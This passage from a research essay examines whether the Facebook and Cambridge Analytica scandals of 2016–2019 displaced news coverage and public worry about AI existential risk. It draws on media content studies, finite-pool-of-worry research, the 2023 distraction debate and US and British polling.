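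By contrast, news about the war and the deficit increased concern about the recession, apparently because reporters kept speculating about how both would affect the economy. Recession news seemed to draw concern away from the other two issues, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, though only two of those were statistically significant, and he described zero-sum competition as a general rule with exceptions. That may overstate the evidence, because he had to fill in most of the 48 weeks by drawing straight lines between polls, and his three issues covered only about 40% of people's answers. The poll question also creates some of the competition, since a person who must choose one most important problem has to drop the old one to name a new one. The recession result is more useful here because coverage of one danger can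 increase concern about another if reporters connect the two, and a reporter could easily connect Facebook's algorithms with AI.

### Who gives up the space?

Even if the space for news is fixed, that doesn't determine which subject loses coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month: 5 on the dangers of AI, 20 on other technology and 75 on everything else. (Real newspapers gave AI danger a far smaller share.) Platform scandals then take up 20 more of the 100 stories than before.

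| Where the 20 slots come from | AI danger | Other technology | Everything else | Platform scandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandals | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0 |
| All subjects, in proportion | 4 | 16 | 60 | 20 |
| Technology stories only | 1 | 4 | 75 | 20 |
| All subjects, but editors add two AI stories | 6 | 16 | 58 | 20 |

Attention is equally scarce in all three cases, but coverage of AI danger changes by different amounts. If every subject gives up a fifth of its space, AI danger loses one story a month, which nobody would notice because stories about AI tend to come in bursts anyway. If only technology stories make room, their number falls from 25 to 5 and AI danger loses four-fifths of its coverage. In the last row, editors who have learned to distrust Facebook's software want more stories about dangerous software of any kind. AI danger first falls to 4 stories and then rises to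 6, with the extra space taken from sport or local politics.

There is some reason to expect a major story to displace coverage of related subjects more than unrelated ones. A technology correspondent who spent March 2018 on Cambridge Analytica had no time to write about Nick Bostrom that month, but a cricket correspondent's work was unaffected. In the four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, killing about 300 people, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government as a target for blame in online news, on Twitter and on blogs. But the owner and the government were blamed for the same disaster, so they competed for attention more directly than Facebook and superintelligence. Editors had also treated the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015 as science or celebrity news, so desks other than technology could print them. The most likely result is between the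 second and third rows, unless reporters saw a connection between the two subjects.

### Is worry limited too?

Newspaper space is at least partly fixed, but it is less obvious that people's capacity for fear is. In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer argued that people have limited emotional resources for coping with losses, which helps explain why they prefer to receive two pieces of bad news on different days. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies risk, applied the idea to climate change as the "finite pool of worry," meaning that when people become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others.

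Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down when unemployment rises* (2010) describes an early example from Argentina. Researchers asked farmers how much they worried about political, economic and climate risks, then showed them a climate forecast. The farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although nothing political had changed. The article also reports that people in California counties where unemployment rose became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue. That is weaker evidence because people had to rank their concerns, and someone who puts jobs first may be as frightened of climate change as before.

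The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

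Although worry about the climate hardly changed, people talked about it much less. In the study's set of about 124 million tweets sent from Britain, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), an earlier presentation of the research, reported the same pattern for terrorism. Some of the better evidence against the finite pool of worry therefore comes from work by Weber, one of its leading proponents, and her colleagues. They suggested that the finite pool may be one of attention.

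*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people, calls the findings mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. Attention and worry are also connected. Leaf Van Boven explained in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) that, in experiments at the university, directing people's attention to an environmental risk even momentarily made it seem more frightening. A threat may therefore come to seem smaller if people stop thinking about it for long enough.

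The pandemic did not reduce British respondents' worry about climate change, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal could still have reduced worry about AI. The respondents had been hearing about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry. Most people in 2016 had heard about superintelligence only from a film or a couple of headlines, and opinions formed so casually could be easier to change. The pandemic studies do give a good reason to examine news coverage and polls separately.

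Fear may also spread from one threat to another. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who had read a newspaper account of a single death gave higher estimates of how often people died from all sorts of causes, including unrelated ones. Psychologists call this affect generalisation. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* describes a version in which worry about one threat especially raises concern about related threats. Someone who came to distrust algorithms because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal might then be more inclined to believe Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI.

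### The distraction argument of 2023

The most direct tests concern the opposite complaint, that worry about extinction from AI takes attention away from existing harms, such as biased software. In the spring of 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the subject returned to the front pages. People who worked on existing harms objected with a distraction argument, a claim that attention to one danger reduces the attention or resources given to another.

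Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in June that people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Nick Clegg of Meta, which had been the main target of the techlash, warned in November that speculation about the future could crowd out "proximate challenges".

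Few of the critics explained how the distraction worked. Blake Richards and colleagues came closest, arguing in Noema magazine that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. They are right, but as with the newspaper's 100 slots, we can't tell from this which subject loses attention. Stories about extinction might have displaced stories about biased software, or stories unrelated to AI, such as those about the royal family.

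Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then reported how worried they were.

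The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried participants considerably more than extinction did. If people had only a small, fixed amount of worry about AI, a sample of that size should have shown some sign of a trade-off.

But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from living through months of coverage. The participants also did not have to skip one subject to read about the other, as a newspaper reader with only ten minutes might. Hoes and Gilardi provide strong evidence against a quick psychological trade-off between the two fears, but very little about what editors, legislators or charitable foundations do.

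The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, made a similar distinction when he responded to their paper. He said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that the argument could also apply to groups that lobby governments, but he did not think events had supported that version either. Since 2023, he said, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work while generally refusing to cooperate.

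Some evidence about institutions comes from a comparison that one AI governance researcher, who was closer to the existential-risk side, made late in 2023:

- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October at the height of the argument, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more catastrophic dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is a better example for the critics, since three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk.
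- Prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the extinction headlines as before them. Whittaker, Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender had sudden jumps.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often take many months to approve a grant, however, so some of these decisions may have predated the headlines.

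The researcher also tried to estimate, from Google searches since January 2022, how interest in existential risk affects searches for AI's present harms. The model accounted for general interest in AI, which could increase searches for both. For most topics, the remaining effect of interest in existential risk was indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, and with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League.

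These numbers can be taken at face value only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. A Senate hearing on AI, or a television interview with one guest on extinction and another on bias, would lead people to look up both subjects, and in the model this would wrongly appear as one search causing the other. The researcher conceded that the causal model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. The analysis is still useful against the more dramatic predictions, because if extinction headlines had badly hurt the other cause, its advocates should have been losing money or followers by the autumn.

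The researcher concluded that the underlying disagreement was about the size of the risks. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is negligible will consider any attention to it wasteful, even if that attention takes nothing from other causes. People on the other side can accept every figure about followers and grants and still want the priorities reversed.

The experiments and the 2023 comparison tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. The techlash raises the reverse question, whether present harms reduced concern about extinction, and the answer could be different. In 2023 both fears were about AI, and ChatGPT had greatly increased newspaper coverage of AI, so both could grow at once. In 2018 the hearings and the whistleblower kept the platforms in the news, while superintelligence had no comparable event. Worry about bias and lost jobs was also widespread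 by 2023 and could probably withstand some competition for attention. None of these studies can show how concern about Facebook affected a less familiar fear five years earlier.

### What each reading predicts for 2016–2019

If absorption is right, stories about AI as an existential risk should have become rarer when platform coverage jumped, as it did after the November 2016 election, around the congressional hearings of autumn 2017 and above all in March and April 2018. They should have become somewhat more common again in the quieter months between. The drop should have been largest on technology desks, and other technology subjects unconnected to Facebook, such as self-driving cars, should also have lost space. A decline that began in 2015 and continued smoothly through the scandals would be evidence against absorption and fit Downs's boredom better. Polls would be a poor test, because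 the pandemic studies suggest that worry can hold steady while attention falls.

If the two worries were independent, the timing of the social media scandals would make no difference to concern about AI. Coverage of superintelligence would rise when Musk said something alarming or a machine beat a champion at a difficult game, and fall when neither had happened for a while. Answers to poll questions about AI would move little or follow news about AI itself, and researchers would keep recruiting and raising money regardless of what Facebook had done. But if total coverage of superintelligence stayed flat through the scandals, that would not quite prove independence. Some newspapers might have dropped the subject to make room for Facebook while others, newly suspicious of software, took it up, and the two effects could cancel out.

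If reframing occurred, it should show more in the content of stories than in their number. Articles about dangerous AI should have been at least as common as before, but with more about personal data, discrimination, manipulation and the power of a few companies, and less about machines that nobody can switch off. Poll respondents should have stayed worried about AI but given different reasons. The same change should appear in the work of individual reporters and politicians.

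## Did news coverage of AI danger fall as the platform scandals grew?

Newspapers published far more about AI in 2017 and 2018, at the height of the platform scandals, than in 2014 and 2015, when Hawking and Musk gave their warnings. Coverage of AI's dangers grew too. It is harder to tell whether stories about human extinction grew as quickly, because few researchers counted them separately, and those who did used small samples or ended their counts too early.

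An ideal test would compare the share of all news stories that were about superintelligence with the share about Facebook, for each week from 2014 to 2019. Each study below covers part of that comparison.

### Before the election

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator* films.

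Fast and Horvitz divided the number of AI articles by the total number the newspaper published that year, so that growth in its website would not look like a rise in AI coverage. By that measure, AI coverage rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control also grew, and in the last years of the series it was more than triple the share in the 1980s.

That tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Because mentions of many of the hopes and fears were rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a paragraph if just one of the three workers had marked it. They checked this rule on a different fear, military AI, and found that about a fifth of the accepted paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to agree removed these errors but lost 41% of the genuine examples. The upward trend is probably real, since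 they found a similar one in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015. But the news data end about five months before Trump's election, so they can only provide a starting point for comparison.

Coverage of AI danger started from a low level. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes two scholars' search of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from 1980 to 2023. They looked for articles that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. They found 9,380, but AI was practically absent from them until after 2015, even though Musk had talked about summoning a demon in 2014. The search would miss stories that described extinction in other words. The scholars also excluded articles about entertainment, which may have removed some that compared AI with films.

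Even so, AI risk had little coverage to lose, so the scandals could mostly only have slowed its growth, as Zhu's model suggests.

### Ethics, threats and regulation

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, continued the count through the election and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They searched five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to 16 September 2018 and found 2,485 articles, of which three trained coders classified a sample of 399. The share of sampled articles that touched on ethics rose from 8.1% in 2017 to 26.8% in 2018. "Threat", which the coders treated as a separate topic, also reached its highest level in 2018.

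These percentages come from a small sample, with 123 articles from 2017 and 142 from 2018. Articles on ethics rose from 10 to 38, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Allowing for sampling error, the true increase was probably between 10 and 27 percentage points. The results for earlier years are much less reliable because the sample contained only 10 articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015. One article changes the 2014 result by ten percentage points, so the sample can't show whether threats made up more of AI news in 2014, the year of Musk's demon remark, than in 2018.

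Chuan and colleagues sampled each year in proportion to the number of articles published, so the rise in sample size from 24 to 142 means that the five newspapers ran about six times as many articles mentioning AI in the first eight and a half months of 2018 as in all of 2015. Even if the proportion about threats had halved over that period, readers would still have come across about three times as many articles about threats.

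"Threat" was the main topic of only 34 of the 399 articles, and the published results do not separate extinction from other threats. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it, while those on misuse, lost jobs and privacy gave more detail.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied a larger collection of 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 by The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology publications Wired and Gizmodo. The number of articles per year peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort the articles by vocabulary into 14 groups, one of which was about government and regulation. That group grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, when the overall total was already falling.

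They also searched the articles for four risks:

| Risk | Articles mentioning it | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data and discrimination | 931 | 30% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 24% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | 621 | 20% |
| False information | 279 | 9% |

The study's list of risks does not include extinction or loss of control, so an article about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would count as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned a listed one, such as hacking. The study therefore cannot test absorption directly.

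It is more useful for judging whether the platform scandals changed what reporters meant by dangerous AI. False information was the complaint most closely tied to the 2016 election, yet it was the rarest of the four risks in articles about AI. If the scandals did change this, they did so more through discrimination and surveillance than through fake news. Reporters also had reasons to write about discrimination that had nothing to do with Facebook. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported that it was biased against black defendants.

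However, the public could not always tell which harms came from AI and which came from technology platforms more broadly, according to a 2021 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI and its effects on society. The report also described recent coverage as heavily concentrated on bias, disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI).

Estimates of how much reporters wrote about bias depend heavily on which words are counted. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) used data from GDELT, a project that monitors online news in 65 languages. Over about two and a half years from January 2017, only 2.4% of articles about AI contained "bias" or a close variant, and 0.99% contained phrases such as "killer robot" or "autonomous weapon". Words about jobs appeared in 17.7%. Nguyen and Hekman's much higher figure for bias comes from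 four English-language outlets and a longer list of words that included "racism" and "sexism". The report did not count mentions of superintelligence, but bias appeared in so few articles that it is unlikely to have displaced every other topic in the world's AI news.

Legislators also paid more attention to AI, even as the Zuckerberg hearings took up their time. The AI Index reports that bills and official reports mentioning AI increased more than tenfold in the 2017–2018 US Congress compared with earlier Congresses. Mentions in the British and Canadian parliaments peaked in 2018, while those in Congress rose again in 2019.

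### Stories about the end of humanity

*Robots vs algorithmes* (Crépel and Cardon, 2022) comes closest to a direct test. It draws on 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms published in 47 American and British newspapers between 2015 and 2019. The yearly number rose by 163%. To check that the database had not simply grown, Crépel and Cardon searched the same newspapers for art, culture, the economy and technology, and those totals stayed fairly level. Coverage of AI therefore grew in the years when absorption predicts a fall in coverage of its dangers.

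The flat total for technology coverage presumably included the Facebook scandals. If stories about platforms and AI both increased while the total hardly changed, stories about other technology topics must have decreased. That would fit the idea that a scandal mainly displaces stories from the same news desk, except that AI coverage did not fall.

Crépel and Cardon then trained a program on 2,000 headlines to recognise articles that were critical or fearful of AI. It picked out 2,091 articles, about 7% of the total, a share that stayed fairly steady from year to year. They grouped these articles by vocabulary. The largest group (22%) concerned web algorithms such as Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommendations and Google's search results. The next largest (18%), "Future of AI", covered machines that might surpass people or wipe them out. Lost jobs made up 14%, killer robots 11% and facial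 recognition 10%.

Crépel and Cardon found that the "Future of AI" group and the web group were both fairly stable over the five years. If platform stories had driven out stories about extinction, the first group should have shrunk as the second grew. Other subjects changed more. Critical articles about killer robots, lost jobs and self-driving cars were concentrated in 2017 and 2018 and fell in 2019, when those about facial recognition and deepfakes jumped. The self-driving car coverage is especially hard to explain by absorption, since it peaked when it should have been losing space.

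The number of articles about extinction can stay the same while their share of AI coverage shrinks. Suppose a newspaper ran 10 stories about extinction among 100 on AI in 2015, and 10 among 263 in 2019, the same 163% growth. Extinction stories would have fallen from 10% of its AI coverage to less than 4%, but someone who read the whole newspaper would have seen just as many. Absorption concerns space in the whole newspaper, so the steady number is evidence against it. The falling share is better evidence for reframing, because an AI story would have become less likely to mention extinction.

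But the web algorithms group was also roughly stable, so its share would have fallen too. Coverage of platforms had not taken over the discussion of AI's dangers. Most of the growth in critical coverage must have come from the smaller groups, such as those on jobs, weapons and facial recognition.

The language of the articles suggests that newspapers wrote about dangerous AI in two ways during the same period. In about half of the critical articles, the threat came from robots or other independent machines. These articles described the victims as "humans" or "humankind", used verbs like "destroy" and "enslave", and gave vague dates such as "the next 50 years". In the other half, the threat came from algorithms inside ordinary services. These articles named particular victims, such as children, black defendants or Facebook users, and used verbs like "censor" and "discriminate". In 2019 newspapers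 were still writing about both who controls AI and whether anyone can control it.

The study has some serious gaps. It begins in January 2015, when the open letter from Puerto Rico was already in the news, so it has no quieter period for comparison. The program classified articles by their headlines, so it would have missed a frightening article with a neutral headline. 18% of 2,091 is only about 376 articles, or roughly 75 a year across 47 newspapers. That is fewer than two per newspaper per year, so one widely reported remark by Musk could noticeably change the total.

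Still, with an 18% share, the subject had not disappeared. In a more recent international sample, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) put existential risk at 6.7% of AI-risk coverage in North America and 9.0% in Europe. These lower figures don't show a decline, because Crépel and Cardon's group was broader and included machines that merely outdo people.

### Searching for "existential risk"

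In June 2023, Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched Nexis, a large archive of news articles, and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that contained "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The number of these articles began to rise around 2017, or after 2018 according to the caption on her graph. Either way, coverage appears to have grown during the techlash or soon after its worst year.

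Raw counts like these can mislead. Archives add publications over time. If Nexis held 1,000 titles in 2014 and 2,000 in 2018, and each published one matching article a year, the count would double even though no newspaper had changed its coverage. An agency story that fifty newspapers reprint may count fifty times. As AI became a more common subject, more articles would also contain both terms by coincidence. A column about the existential risk that Brexit posed to carmakers would match if it also mentioned AI in factories.

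The phrase was also specialist language. Musk's famous 2014 remark used the words "existential threat", so a report that quoted only those words would not match the phrase. Some of the later rise may have come from journalists adopting the researchers' preferred term.

All these problems make later coverage look larger relative to earlier coverage, so they could hide a modest real decline. Nerlich presented the search as a brief survey for a blog post, and it is most useful for showing who was speaking and when. The British newspapers she then read contained only about 200 matching articles from 2007 to June 2023, or roughly a dozen a year.

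### The spring of 2018

Yearly totals could hide a short gap in coverage of AI danger. If the platform scandals drew coverage away from the subject, the gap should be clearest in March and April 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica story broke and Zuckerberg testified to Congress.

Weekly internet search data measure public interest, though not news coverage. Brookings' *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data* tracked American Google searches from 23 April 2017 to 27 April 2018. Searches about privacy were steady until the Cambridge Analytica news, then peaked. Searches about AI reached one of their highest peaks of the year in April 2018, the month of the hearings. Searches for the two topics also broadly rose and fell together, which suggests that interest in privacy did not displace interest in AI.

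Brookings linked the April peak in searches to the European Union's announcement of a plan for AI research, but that seems unlikely to have interested so many Americans. Zuckerberg told Congress that month that AI would clean up Facebook, and his testimony may explain the peak at least as well. Matching peaks to events by eye cannot show which explanation is right. Google also reports searches only as a percentage of the highest point, not as counts, and someone who searches for AI may be looking for a job rather than worrying about extinction.

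The AI Index found that American searches for "artificial intelligence" declined slowly from early 2018 until its data ended in August 2019. If Facebook's scandals had caused that decline, searches should have recovered somewhat in the quieter months after the hearings. Such a long, gradual decline looks more like the result of a fashionable subject becoming familiar.

Newspapers also covered the older fear of AI during the scandal itself. On 6 April 2018, four days before Zuckerberg appeared in the Senate, The Washington Post published Musk's warning, from a documentary released that week, that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape". One article is weak evidence about the total amount of coverage, but it shows that a famous person's alarming remark about AI could still get into a major newspaper at the busiest point of the Facebook story.

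### What else could have reduced coverage?

Some kinds of AI coverage did fall towards the end of the 2010s. Fading novelty is a likely cause. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) analysed 10,089 articles about AI and automation from The New York Times and The Washington Post between 1985 and 2020. Articles about work and education both peaked in 2016, at 383 and 234 respectively, and articles about art began to decline in 2017. The paper suggests that coverage might have passed its peak.

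Those declines began too early for Cambridge Analytica to have caused them. They were also uneven. Articles about health kept increasing until 2019, and articles about politics peaked that year, partly because of deepfakes and fears about elections. A general shortage of news space should have reduced coverage of more of these subjects at once. The exact dates are uncertain, since Crépel and Cardon found that critical articles about jobs were most common in 2017 and 2018. But neither study shows a sudden drop in spring 2018.

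Crépel and Cardon thought newspapers had begun with the most seductive subjects, such as self-driving cars and sex robots, and had lost interest when the machines fell short of what was promised. One might expect interest in superintelligence to have fallen even further, because in 2018 it was still a prediction and reporters had no product to test. Cools and colleagues identified a "Frankenstein's monster" type of article, in which AI threatens humanity, but they included articles about machines taking people's jobs and gave no yearly figures, so their study cannot show whether readers or editors lost interest in extinction in particular.

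New events, or the lack of them, may also explain the change. The table below lists the main counts beside each year's news. Its third column gives the number of AI articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample, which rose and fell with total coverage in their five newspapers.

| Year | Platform news | Articles in sample | News about AI and its dangers | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Few scandals | 10 | Hawking's article, Bostrom's book, Musk's "demon" | AI practically absent from "apocalypse" articles (The Conversation) |
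| 2015 | First report on Cambridge Analytica, in December | 24 | Two open letters, founding of OpenAI | AI still practically absent from "apocalypse" articles |
| 2016 | False election stories | 67 | A DeepMind program beats a Go champion | Articles on AI and work peak at 383 (Cools and colleagues) |
| 2017 | Hearings on Russian posts | 123, of which 10 touch on ethics | Musk calls for regulation, new letter on autonomous weapons | "Existential risk" articles begin to rise (Nerlich) |
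| 2018 | Cambridge Analytica, Zuckerberg's testimony | 142 by mid-September, of which 38 touch on ethics | Hawking dies, report on malicious uses of AI | Total AI articles peak (Nguyen and Hekman) |
| 2019 | $5 billion penalty for Facebook | Not covered | No major new warning | Facial recognition and deepfake stories jump (Crépel and Cardon) |

Nerlich's history of the British coverage lists several events for 2017. In July, Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk" for civilisation. In August, he and 115 other specialists from 26 countries called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in October DeepMind announced a program that had taught itself Go without studying any human games. For 2018, Nerlich lists mainly the report on malicious uses of AI, which concerned attacks by people. She has no entry for 2019, and the next is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* in 2020. Any fall in extinction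 stories between 2017 and 2019 could therefore have happened without the Facebook scandals, because reporters had less to write about.

Coverage from the spring of 2018 is especially hard to interpret because Hawking died on 14 March, three days before the Cambridge Analytica story appeared. Obituaries that recalled his warnings may have briefly increased coverage of AI risk just as the scandal began, and afterwards journalists had lost one of the two people they quoted most often on the subject. If weekly article counts rose in mid-March and fell in April, it would look as if the Facebook scandal had displaced coverage of AI risk, even if it had no effect.

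Some people who worked on AI risk may also have preferred less attention. The Puerto Rico conference had excluded reporters, and two people involved in the open letter complained about the headlines that followed. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supported a movement that was becoming an important source of money and staff for AI safety, published *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. It argued that the mass media distort complicated ideas, and recommended slower methods such as long conversations and in-depth writing. The advice applied to the movement's ideas in general, but superintelligence was an obvious example of a subject that newspapers got wrong.

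Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, reached a related conclusion in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), that persuading AI researchers to want safer systems was at least as important as imposing rules on them. People trying to persuade researchers have a reason to avoid making alarming statements about their work to newspapers. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that had worried about superintelligence since the early 2000s, announced that it would no longer publish most of its new research by default. It did so for fear of helping others build dangerous systems, rather than to avoid reporters. In January 2024 it made communication with the public and policymakers a higher priority than research.

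Other organisations were still seeking public attention. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a set of AI principles, including one on catastrophic and existential risks. Musk and Hawking were among the signatories. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about advanced AI, that August. In November the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that hunt people, which quickly gained millions of views.

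Because some groups were cautious, fewer researchers were probably willing to explain alignment to reporters. This caution does little to explain a fall in the number of stories, though, because newspapers had always relied more on Musk and Hawking than on the institutes, and Musk showed no sign of wanting less publicity.

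## Did the public become less worried about AI?

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about AI. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

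The first figure measures worry, while the second, like counts of newspaper articles, measures only salience. People who read more about AI are not necessarily more afraid of it. In the spring of 2015, a Monmouth University poll asked Americans how much they had heard about AI and whether they feared it might threaten the existence of the human race. Of those who had heard a lot, 44% were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. College graduates complicate the comparison because they had heard more about AI than other people and worried much less. Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that frightening headlines increase fear of catastrophe. But the differences in the Monmouth poll are so small that somewhat less coverage of superintelligence would probably not have changed national polls much.

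### Before and after the techlash

Monmouth polled 1,005 adults by telephone in 2015, eleven weeks after the open letter from Puerto Rico, and found that 44% were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence, while 55% were not. When Monmouth put the same question to 805 adults in January 2023, 55% were worried. Allowing for sampling error in both polls, the true increase was probably between 4 and 18 percentage points. The share who were "very worried" rose from 16% to 25%. According to Pew, Americans' opinion of technology companies fell sharply during the first half of that period.

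Monmouth's other questions about the effects of AI got almost the same answers as before. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. If the techlash had turned people's attention from extinction to everyday harms, one would expect these shares to have risen instead of worry about extinction. But Monmouth did not ask in 2015 about privacy, surveillance or manipulation, so it could have missed a shift towards those worries. The second poll also came two months after the release of ChatGPT, which 60% of respondents had heard of, and the whole increase in worry about extinction could have happened in those two months.

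The British figures are more useful because some date from after the techlash but before ChatGPT. Since 2016, the polling company YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. It has also asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat.

| Survey | Chose robots or AI as a likely cause | Wanted government plans for robots and AI |
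|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 5% | 27% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 43% |
| February 2022 | 7% | 44% |
| Mid-2023 | 17% | 64% |

In its 2023 article, YouGov reported 64% support for government plans, up 37 points since 2016 and 20 points since the previous year, which implies 27% in 2016 and 44% in February 2022. The 27% matches the figure YouGov had published earlier. The 44% is one point above the published result for January 2022, probably because it comes from a second survey that YouGov ran a few weeks later.

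Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* dates the first survey to 11 and 12 September 2016, two months before Trump's election. The period between the first two rows of the table therefore covers the Russian posts, Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion penalty. Over that period, the share who saw AI as a likely cause of extinction barely changed, and part of the two-point rise may be rounding. Support for government plans against AI rose by 16 points, more than for any other threat in the survey. The pandemic may have made Britons keener on planning in general, but that can't explain most of the increase, since support for plans against climate change rose by only 6 points and against nuclear war by 3.

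The two questions probably gave different results because the first let respondents choose only three threats, while the question about plans had no such limit. But the question about plans was vaguer, and some people who wanted plans for AI may have been thinking of harms less severe than extinction.

YouGov's second survey of 2022 also happens to test whether a sudden fear of one threat pushes out fear of another. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share who named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose from 43% to 61%, but YouGov found that the figures for all the other causes were effectively unchanged. This was partly because many people had not used all the choices they were allowed, so they could add nuclear war without removing anything. YouGov's January tables imply that those who gave an answer chose about 2.4 causes each. AI's share, at 7%, also had little room to fall.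 Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of fear to divide among threats.

### Polls from 2017 to 2019

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), describes the most detailed poll taken during the techlash. They surveyed 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018, two months after Zuckerberg testified. Each person considered five problems drawn at random from a list of 13, and rated how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

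Respondents thought the most likely problems were data privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content. They rated a second group, which included self-driving cars, unemployment, and bias in hiring, about 7% less likely. They rated bias in criminal justice and "critical AI systems failures" about 5% less likely than the second group.

Two of the 13 problems involved loss of control. One was "value alignment", described in the survey as AI systems unintentionally acting against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. Respondents' ratings placed it in the middle group. The other was critical systems failures, in which an accident with military or infrastructure AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents rated these failures as less important than value alignment, though they would be far worse. Zhang and Dafoe concluded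 that respondents gave lower ratings to problems they considered unlikely, so a low rating need not mean they didn't care.

This ranking is the best polling evidence for reframing. Three of the top four problems resembled the complaints against Facebook, and Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering all four widely at the time. But nobody had asked the public about the same list in 2014, when people might also have ranked privacy above loss of control. The question also covered only the next ten years, which favours problems that already exist. In a separate question about 15 global risks over the same period, AI came near the bottom for both likelihood and impact.

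More people were pessimistic when the question had no time limit. Zhang and Dafoe asked about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Of the respondents, 34% expected it to be harmful, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 26% expected it to be good for humanity.

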